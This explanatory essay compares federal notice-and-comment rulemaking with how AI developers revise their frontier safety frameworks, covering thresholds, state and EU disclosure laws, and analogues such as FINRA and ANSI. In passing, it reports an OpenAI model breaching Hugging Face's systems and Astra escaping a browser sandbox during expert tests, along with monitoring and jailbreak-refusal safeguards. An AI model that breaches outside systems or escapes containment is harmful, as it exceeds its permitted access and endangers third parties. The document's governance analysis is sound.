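# Notice-and-comment procedure as a model for changing AI companies' safety frameworks

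## What safety frameworks are and how agencies change rules

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The developer publishes the policy, applies it and can rewrite it. Notice-and-comment procedure is the process a United States federal agency must normally follow to make or change a binding rule. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them, gives its reasons and faces review in court. Congress set out the core of this procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Safety frameworks date only from 2023, and developers have largely set their own terms for changing them.

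### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025, most of them after the summit: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and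 Zhipu AI.

Safety frameworks vary a lot, but most of their content concerns capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards or governance. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Safeguards are the protections, such as security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or filters on what users can get out of it. Governance covers who in the company makes these decisions and who checks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between thresholds and safeguards as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of danger passes a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a developer that can't provide that protection should stop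 developing or deploying the model until it can.

Not every framework has all of these parts. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updating the document.

The wording is also often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their stronger criticism is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment qualified by phrases like "as appropriate". This matters for any procedure for changing the text, because a developer whose wording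 is vague enough can change its conduct without amending its framework.

### One threshold in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model has since crossed. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The fear is that a single actor could then hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

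OpenAI says it will halt further development at this threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply this text to a real model in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements, and kept testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, the company also tested it on 20 more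 recent ones, and during this work the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain malicious code, and ran commands on the underlying machine.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra was its first Critical model and that it judged the new safeguards good enough for release. The safeguards included training that made Astra refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (an earlier model refused 59%), monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

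OpenAI decided whether the model had crossed the threshold, what a Critical standard of protection consists of, and whether the safeguards met it. It also controlled the text of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August, while this was under way, the company said it was rewriting the framework, after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There is no sign that OpenAI loosened the threshold to release Astra; the September announcement restates the two conditions from 2025 almost word for word. But the public had no right to see a draft of the new framework or to comment on it.

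Frameworks also mix promises of different strength. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and as "a living document". For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections at least as strong as they are. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". In the plainer first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Eight revisions separate the two versions, five of them from 2026.

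### How an agency changes a rule

Suppose a federal agency requires chemical plants to inspect their ammonia tanks every six months. Its engineers now believe that sensors on the tank walls work better than inspections, so the agency wants to require sensors and cut inspections to one every two years. The existing rule has the force of law, so the agency can't just post a new one on its website. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, sets out what the agency must do first.

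The agency first publishes a notice of the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either the rule's terms or a description of the subjects and issues. Since 2023 it must also point to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Plant operators and people who live near the tanks learn from the notice what is coming while they can still do something about it. They can also offer evidence more easily on a definite proposal, such as "one inspection every two years," than on a statement such as "the agency is reviewing its approach."

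Between publishing the proposal and deciding on it, the agency holds a comment period, during which outsiders may respond. It must accept written data, views and arguments, but it can normally choose whether to hold a hearing. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. Suppose this agency allows 60. A sensor manufacturer writes in support, a firefighters' union sends records of eleven sensors that failed in freezing weather, and several hundred residents write to oppose the whole idea.

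The comment period exists mainly to bring in information, not to hold a vote, so the union's one table of failures may well count for more than the residents' several hundred letters. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the people a decision affects are likely to have "special local knowledge" that the agency's experts lack. He also says public participation makes the decision more legitimate, and the residents' letters do contribute to that.

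After considering the comments and reaching a decision, the agency must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have read the Act to require that this statement of reasons answer significant comments, and for a major rule it can run to hundreds of pages. Our agency therefore has to address the frozen sensors. It might require heated housings, show that all eleven failures came from one faulty batch, or keep an inspection every winter. Writing the reasons down helps the decision-makers notice weak ones, since a reason that went unchallenged in a meeting can look weak on paper next to the evidence against it. The reasons must also be the true ones. As Caputo points out, an agency can't defend itself afterwards with a plausible justification that played no part in the decision.

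An agency must normally publish a final rule at least 30 days before its effective date, the day from which the changed text governs conduct. Plants can use the time to buy sensors. But section 553 makes an exception for a rule that "relieves a restriction", so the agency could let plants drop their half-yearly inspections at once, even though the duty to install sensors has to wait 30 days. The delay protects those who must obey a rule from sudden new burdens, but neighbours who were counting on the inspections could lose them immediately.

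If the union still thinks the agency got it wrong, and the change harms its members, it can sue. Section 706, in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), requires the court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Other grounds, listed in OpenJurist's copy of the section, include acting beyond the agency's legal authority and skipping a required procedure. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks that the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. The judges read the record, meaning the material the agency had before it and the reasons it gave, and check whether the material supports the reasons. They do not decide whether two years is the right interval, because they are in no position to know. If the agency never mentioned the frozen sensors, the court can throw out the new rule,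 which usually restores the six-monthly inspections.

Outsiders can also start the process. Under section 553, any interested person may petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, so the union could ask the agency to reconsider its position on sensors. Under section 706, a court can compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed.

Much of what agencies publish is exempt from notice and comment. An agency may skip the procedure when it has good cause, and it need not use it for "general statements of policy", which announce how the agency means to use its discretion without binding itself or anyone else. The second exemption complicates the comparison with AI developers. A framework that its developer describes as voluntary and living looks much more like a statement of policy than like the tank rule, and an agency might not have had to invite comments on a similar document.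 Laws that penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, as California's now does, make the frameworks more like binding rules.

### From the agency to the developer

Caputo writes about when people should let AI systems make governance decisions, but his account of administrative law also explains why it might help with AI companies. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it can drift from its original aims. Procedure partly makes up for what the legislature and courts don't know. The public is in much the same position with an AI developer, which holds most of the evidence about its own models.

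Notice-and-comment procedure is an imperfect model for changing safety frameworks. The tank agency writes rules for others, whereas a developer writes its framework for itself, so a developer that relaxes a safeguard is deciding on its own relief. The agency's steps also depend on one another. It considers the union's table carefully partly because a judge may later ask about it, and it is not obvious how careful it would be without a judge.

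Notice and comment could also delay changes to a framework. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. If those tests had shown that the framework itself needed changing, 60 days of comments and 30 days of waiting would have taken more than three times as long, not counting the time to read and answer the comments. If the change strengthened the framework, the weaker text would have stayed in force throughout. So each step needs to be examined separately to see whether it would still supply information, warning, discipline or a usable record when a private company is rewriting its own safety framework, and how much delay that would justify.

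## How developers change their frameworks now, and what the law requires

Developers have written their own rules, mostly short ones, for changing their safety frameworks. California and the European Union have added legal duties, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Almost all of these rules concern what a developer must publish after it decides on a change, and none requires it to consult the public before deciding.

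### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's clause on changes is the easiest to follow over time because the company has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who runs the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic must then publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", record the differences in a changelog and keep the current version on its website.

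The board consults the Trust but doesn't need its consent, so it could adopt a change that the Trust opposed. However, since version 3.2 of the framework, in April 2026, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval when choosing external reviewers for its risk reports, which are published assessments of how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic's promise about timing used to be a little stronger. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to note any update in the document before implementing it. It kept the idea in version 2.0, and in version 2.2, from May 2025, it still promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". It introduced the words "prior to or on" in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic didn't mention this change in the changelog, where it described the whole revision as "a comprehensive rewrite" and linked to a post for the details.

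The switch probably changed little in practice. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of updates on its website, and the entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 carry the dates those versions took effect. If Anthropic posted the texts on those days, it published them at most a few hours before they took effect. The post introducing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) is also dated the day that version took effect. But under the new wording, a critic who wants a week's warning can no longer point to the company's own promise.

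Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the most recent dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in November was the August risk report.

### The record Anthropic keeps

Anthropic documents changes to its framework unusually well. For five of its eight revisions, it has published a redline, a copy of the new text with every difference from the old one marked. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found no other developer that publishes redlines, and found that most material changes were missing from developers' own accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on recent changes to the RSP that covers the spring and summer revisions.

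Version 3.0 is one of the three revisions without a redline. Because it was a complete rewrite, a redline would have shown almost everything as new, so the lack of one may matter less here. But it was also the revision for which the changelog did not list the changes, so readers had to rely on the post or compare the two documents.

Anthropic's accounts of the same revision don't always match. On its website, Anthropic described version 3.1, of April 2026, as making "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The changelog inside the policy listed three changes, including one to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports, which the website omitted. In the changelog, Anthropic also acknowledged that the new wording of one threshold involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic published both accounts, so this hardly looks like concealment,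 but someone who read only the website would have got a slightly wrong idea of the revision.

Version 3.1 is also the best evidence in Anthropic's record that comments could be useful. Anthropic released it 37 days after version 3.0 because readers had noticed two unclear passages. One was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could have meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress or in researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, so a model might have crossed the threshold on one reading and not on the other. A comment period before February would have given readers a chance to find this problem before the threshold took effect.

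Anthropic revised the same threshold again in July. People had asked whether it would count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, explaining in the changelog that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the trend might just continue. According to Zinner, the company disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

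Anthropic settled its definition of the threshold in July, with no duty to show anyone a draft, and applied it four months later to a decision of great public interest. METR, which reviewed the relevant part of the August risk report, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. There is no sign that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the November announcement is evidence against that. But outsiders who disagreed with the July definition had no occasion to argue about it before it mattered.

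### Changing the rules without amending the text

An amendment clause has an effect only when a developer thinks it needs to amend its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and some of these can be hard to distinguish from changes to the policy.

In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy along with a list of places where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy itself, as one reading of the policy required. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Version 2.0 clarified the rule on test tasks and extended the deadline to six months.

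Anthropic disclosed all this itself and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It argued, reasonably, that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. But Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one, and the public learned of the lapse and the new deadline at the same time.

Some frameworks also let developers lower protections in response to competitors. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic reserved the right to reduce its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

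OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar provision with more conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and it stays more protective than the rival. People would at least learn from the acknowledgement that OpenAI was relaxing something, but OpenAI could still issue it on the day the lower standard took effect.

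### The other developers' clauses

The other developers have less detailed rules for changing their frameworks. Zhu counts five framework versions from xAI, four from Google DeepMind, and two each from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework came closest to Anthropic's approach. Microsoft planned to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer would review any update before adoption, and Microsoft would publish updates when it adopted them, where appropriate. That qualification would allow Microsoft to adopt a change without publishing it.

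The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework deals more with when to review the framework than with how to announce changes. The company committed to reviewing it at least once a year, and sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework was no longer adequate or that the company's adherence to it had slipped badly. After a review, the company may revise its thresholds, tests or protections. Regular reviews let outsiders know roughly when to send in evidence, but outsiders have no draft to respond to.

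At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework's design and use, and the company's leadership has the final say. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework gave outsiders some warning but no draft to comment on.

Meta expects to update its February 2025 framework as the technology develops, but the framework does not specify a procedure for doing so. xAI has revised its framework four times and, according to Zhu, has never published an account of its changes, so readers have to find and compare the versions themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have published a list or written description of the changes with each new version.

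### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether the duty applies.

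SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, whereas a federal agency must generally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that a model it plans to release on Wednesday has not passed a test that its framework requires. If its own rules let it drop the requirement on Tuesday, it can release the model on Wednesday without breaking the amended framework. It could publish the new text and the justification four weeks later, and until then the public might still be reading the old text.

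SB 53 does not make a developer wait before changing its framework, but leaving the outdated text on its website would be a legal risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, and the old text might count as one. The developer would also eventually have to defend its justification for the change in public, which could deter some companies.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document and failing to follow the framework.

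For Anthropic, the duty mainly concerns a document other than the RSP. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.4 of the RSP that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Zhu found that one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, closely follows the law by committing Anthropic to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its portal, so outsiders who read the changelog can't check it against them there.

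Because the two documents are separate, Anthropic could probably change the RSP without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as it left the compliance framework alone. The RSP's own clause requires Anthropic to record what changed, but not to give reasons. Anthropic often gives reasons anyway, as it did for the July threshold, but it may have a weaker duty to explain changes to the document that outsiders follow most closely.

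### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will add little for a developer that already complies with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same basic requirement that a developer publish its new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and its officials' duties will include reading the frameworks.

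The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires faster disclosure, but to a regulator rather than the public. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A signatory must give each framework update a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. It must send the update to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, within five business days of confirming it. It may have to publish a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

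The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers frameworks. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

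Suppose a developer subject to all these rules confirms a material change on Monday 1 March 2027 and applies it at once. It must send the update to the AI Office by 8 March, and California and New York law require it to publish the new text and the justification by 31 March. If it had also made Anthropic's promise, it would have to publish the text on 1 March. A federal agency that wanted a rule to take effect on 1 March, with 60 days for comments and the usual 30-day wait, would have had to publish its proposal by 1 December 2026.

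### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the state duties but had not done so by November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. None of them covers how a developer changes its framework. But if a federal agency wrote the detailed requirements, it would normally have to use notice and comment to change them. The full procedure would then apply to some of what is now in voluntary frameworks.

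Other versions of a federal law might leave the public with less than it has now. In October somebody leaked a draft bill by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the proposed Frontier Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. A federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a similar rule would also remove the duty to justify changes. President Donald Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws, through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state's statute.

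The leak also gave the public an accidental comment period. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. This shows that Anthropic can respond to objections to an unfinished text within weeks. However, the text was a bill rather than a safety framework, and a company that wants Congress to pass something has a special reason to listen to critics.

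### Whether anyone must take comments

None of these companies or laws requires public comment before a framework changes. The nearest thing in Anthropic's policies is version 2.0's invitation to other organisations working on AI risk evaluations or safety standards to email suggestions. That version also thanked "many external groups" for their guidance on the policy. The outsiders Anthropic consults may give better-informed advice than most public comments would, but Anthropic chooses whom to consult and has no duty to publish their advice or respond to it.

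The table lists what each developer has promised and what each law requires when a framework changes. Dates in brackets show which version of a company's framework the entry describes.

| | Notice before the change | Public comment | Reasons | Outside review of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None; new text out by the effective date | Not required | Must record differences, need not explain them | Board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
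| OpenAI (April 2025) | None | Not required | Must acknowledge lowering safeguards because of a rival | None required |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | None | Not required | None required | None required |
| Meta (February 2025) | None | Not required | None required | None required |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | None; published on adoption, where appropriate | Not required | None required | None; an internal officer reviews updates |
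| xAI (2025) | None | Not required | None required, and none given for four revisions | None required |
| California, SB 53 | None; text due within 30 days after | Not required | Justification for material changes | No prior review; attorney general can sue over violations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None; text due within 30 days after | Not required | Justification for material changes | No prior review; state office oversees, attorney general can sue |
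| EU Code of Practice | None; AI Office gets the update within five business days after | Not required | Changelog of how and why | AI Office receives the update but need not approve it |
| US federal agency, for comparison | Published proposal, then usually 30 days before the rule takes effect | Required | Required, including answers to significant comments | Courts, if someone harmed by the rule sues |

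## When private bodies are held to public procedures

No developer has to consult the public before it changes its safety framework. Agencies have to because Congress lets them make law for other people, and a company that writes a policy for itself has no such power. But some private bodies also have to announce rule changes and take comments, including stock exchanges, accredited standards bodies and California homeowners' associations. The reasons for these requirements differ, and some apply to AI developers better than others.

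### Whether a company is enough like an agency

In the ammonia example, people who live near the tanks may comment on the agency's proposal even though the rule would require nothing of them. Section 553 lets "interested persons" take part, which includes people who bear a risk as well as the firms that must follow the rule.

The people safety frameworks protect are in much the same position as the neighbours. If a developer loosens its protections against biological weapons, most of the people who might fall ill have never signed a contract with the company, and many have never used its products. They can't protect themselves by switching to a more careful rival, because the first developer's model could still be used to harm them.

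But the neighbours have a right to comment only because a government agency is making the rule. If the plant's owner rewrote its internal inspection manual, within the law, it wouldn't normally have to consult them. A safety framework looks more like the manual than the rule. The developer uses it to tell its own staff what to do with its own models, and when Anthropic changes its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI doesn't have to do anything differently.

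State law has weakened this objection. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks but largely lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The state therefore enforces rules that the developer wrote, and the developer can change those rules without showing anyone a draft. This delegation is odd because each developer can bind only itself, but it still gives the developer more delegated power than the plant's owner has with an ordinary manual.

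A company could also argue that it should be free to withdraw promises it made voluntarily. Since January 2026 this argument has only partly applied in California, where a large developer can rewrite its framework but must have one. It still applies to promises that go beyond what the law requires, and a heavier procedure for changing those could backfire. A developer that must consult the public before relaxing a promise has a reason to make fewer promises, or to write them in the vague terms that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

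Finally, companies may still need a comment procedure even though owners can replace their management, customers can leave and legislatures can pass laws. Agencies answer to a legislature too, and Congress still made them take comments. Owners and customers are also a doubtful check on catastrophic risk, because they would benefit from a faster release while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

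The case for a duty to consult therefore seems reasonably good where a law relies on the developer's text. It is much weaker for a purely voluntary promise, where the developer's power over its own property is almost the only thing that resembles an agency's power to make rules.

### What the agencies' own law would exempt

Even if the Administrative Procedure Act covered AI developers, it might not require them to take comments. Many frameworks resemble the policy statements that the Act exempts. The text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* also exempts "interpretative rules", in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means. Jordan, in *Rulemaking*, writes that these exemptions take "the vast majority of agency statements" out of notice and comment. Levin, in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, suggests that no other issue of rulemaking procedure may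 be as important as these exemptions or come before the federal courts as often.

The United States Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) deals with how an agency may change a text that is exempt from notice and comment. The dispute was over whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. In 1999 and 2001 the Department of Labor said they were, in 2006 it said they were not, and in 2010 it said again that they were. It never asked for comments on any of these positions.

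The Mortgage Bankers Association sued over the last change, relying on a doctrine of the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that doctrine, an agency that significantly revised a settled interpretation of its regulation had in effect amended the regulation, so it had to take comments. The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine without dissent. It read the Act to require the same procedure for amending a rule as for issuing it. Since the department hadn't needed to take comments on its first interpretation, it didn't need to take them on the later ones.

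Applying the same principle to safety frameworks would not help critics much. Anthropic had no duty to take comments on the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would have no duty to take them on the eight revisions since. The Court also distinguished amending a text, which means changing its words, from interpreting it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can decide what an unclear threshold means without changing its wording. An agency could do the same without taking comments, even if the threshold were part of a binding rule.

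However, as the Court pointed out, interpretive rules "do not have the force and effect of law", and policy statements don't either. An agency that uses the exemption therefore can't penalise a company simply for departing from the text. By contrast, California can penalise a developer that departs from its framework under SB 53.

On this reasoning, Anthropic should take comments on its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. Strangely, it could keep changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which outsiders actually read and argue about, without asking anyone.

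People affected by agency texts exempt from notice and comment also have some protection that people affected by a framework lack. When the Mortgage Bankers Association argued that sudden changes of interpretation were unfair, the Court replied that agencies still face arbitrary-and-capricious review. It added that Congress can protect people who relied on an earlier interpretation, as it had for some employers. Nobody reviews a developer's reinterpretation of its framework this way.

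An agency may also do more than the Act requires. The Court repeated an earlier ruling that agencies are "free to grant additional procedural rights", although judges generally can't impose them. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in its Recommendation 76-5 that agencies had often taken comments on policy statements and interpretations despite the exemption, in part because these can be barely distinguishable from binding rules. Plenty of agencies have apparently found comments worth having even when a court couldn't require them, and a developer could come to the same view about its framework.

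### Stock exchanges and FINRA

A US stock exchange is a private organisation, often a company with shareholders, but it can't change its rules at will. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, is one too. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, codified in *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, applies to both.

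An exchange that wants to change a rule files the proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice and takes comments, generally for 21 days, according to FINRA. The SEC must approve the change, reject it or open proceedings within 45 days of publication, which it can extend to 90. If it opens proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, or 240 with an extension.

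The SEC can't normally approve a rule change in the first 30 days. It must approve any change it finds consistent with the securities laws and reject any other, so it can't turn down a rule merely because it would have written a different one. If it misses its deadline, the change counts as approved.

If the SEC published a proposal on 1 March 2027, it could approve the change on 31 March at the earliest. Its ordinary deadline would be 15 April, and its latest possible deadline would be 27 October.

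FINRA often consults before any of this starts. It can publish a proposal for comment itself, typically for one to two months, and it posts the comment letters on its website. It has lengthened its default comment period from 45 to 60 days. When the SEC takes its own comments, the SEC's staff typically ask FINRA to respond to them. If the comments warrant a substantial change, FINRA's staff need new permission from its board.

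Many changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them, without the wait. These include changes that only set a fee, concern the body's own administration, or state a "policy, practice, or interpretation" about an existing rule. The SEC can add other categories, including one for changes that the filer designates as "non-controversial". FINRA used this category on 2 June 2025 for a change about staying certain expulsions, and the SEC (2025) dated its notice asking for comments 11 June, nine days after the change took effect. A separate emergency track covers changes that the SEC thinks necessary to protect investors, keep markets orderly or safeguard funds.

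The fast tracks have grown and are in regular use. The SEC expected its *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules* (2008) to let a broader range of changes qualify for immediate effect. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a change of 20 November 2026 to FINRA's rule on clearly erroneous trades. The change took effect immediately, while the public had 21 days from publication to comment.

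The SEC can suspend a fast-tracked change within 60 days of its filing, and must then open proceedings to decide whether to approve it. It used this power in 2021 against fee changes for a data product called cToM (Federal Register, 2021). An exchange's interests conflict most obviously with its customers' over fees, yet Congress put fee changes on the fast track, so a change is not necessarily harmless because it is on that track.

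Section 19(b) treats statements of policy more strictly than the Administrative Procedure Act does. FINRA can reinterpret one of its rules with immediate effect, but it has to file the new interpretation, the public can comment on it, and the SEC has 60 days to intervene. This looks like a better model for safety frameworks than a complete exemption. In early 2026, readers found that Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had two possible meanings. Under such a rule, the company could have corrected the threshold immediately but would still have had to accept objections to the correction.

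But Congress imposed these duties on bodies with power over others. Courthouse News describes self-regulatory organisations as deriving their authority from the SEC and acting as "quasi-governmental agencies". FINRA can expel a brokerage firm, and most firms that deal with the public can't do business without belonging to it. No AI developer can expel a rival from the industry, and developers have no regulator in the SEC's position. Much of section 19(b) sets deadlines for a regulator that must approve the change, so without one the procedure would shrink to filing, publication and comments.

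### Standards bodies

Congress requires FINRA to take comments, but nobody requires standards bodies to do so in the same way. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, accredits organisations that write technical standards and approves the results as American National Standards. An organisation must follow ANSI's procedures to get that label.

The *ANSI Essential Requirements* (2015) give anyone with "a direct and material interest" the right to participate by stating a position and its basis, having that position considered, and appealing. The requirements cover revising and withdrawing a standard as well as creating one. ANSI (2026) says the 2025 edition remains in force, and it told accredited bodies to return a compliance form by 9 March.

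Comment periods vary in length. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is accredited to develop some standards, and its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) sets a minimum of 30 days when the full text is published. A committee revising two safety standards for woodworking machinery gave the public 45 days, from 24 July to 7 September 2026, according to Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards*.

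Outsiders can sometimes object even earlier. The AMC Institute, another accredited body, gives them 30 days from the announcement of a new project to argue in writing that it would duplicate or conflict with an existing standard. If anyone does, the institute must arrange a discussion among the relevant groups within 90 days, before it can put the draft out for public review. An AI developer could adopt this idea with little effort by announcing, before it has settled on new wording, that it plans to revisit a threshold.

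The standards are voluntary. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) stresses that companies adopt them more because of market forces than government orders. So the objection that a company holds no public power would also apply to standards bodies, yet they still take comments. They do so because they want the label, which is valuable because other people rely on it.

Regulators sometimes rely on private standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses some for use in its own work, and in 2026 it wanted more public review of drafts as part of an effort to endorse standards faster, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Two ANS standards open for public comment* (2026). The society had previously announced its drafts only in ANSI's weekly bulletin. It now also posts them on its own website, starting with a pair that included a standard for analysing aircraft crashes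 into reactors.

The agency asked for more comments even though it was in a hurry, presumably because it is easier to endorse a text quickly when outsiders have already had a chance to find its problems. The same could be true of a regulator that wanted to rely on a developer's framework, for instance as evidence that the company had taken reasonable care. California relies on frameworks more passively, enforcing them without endorsing their contents.

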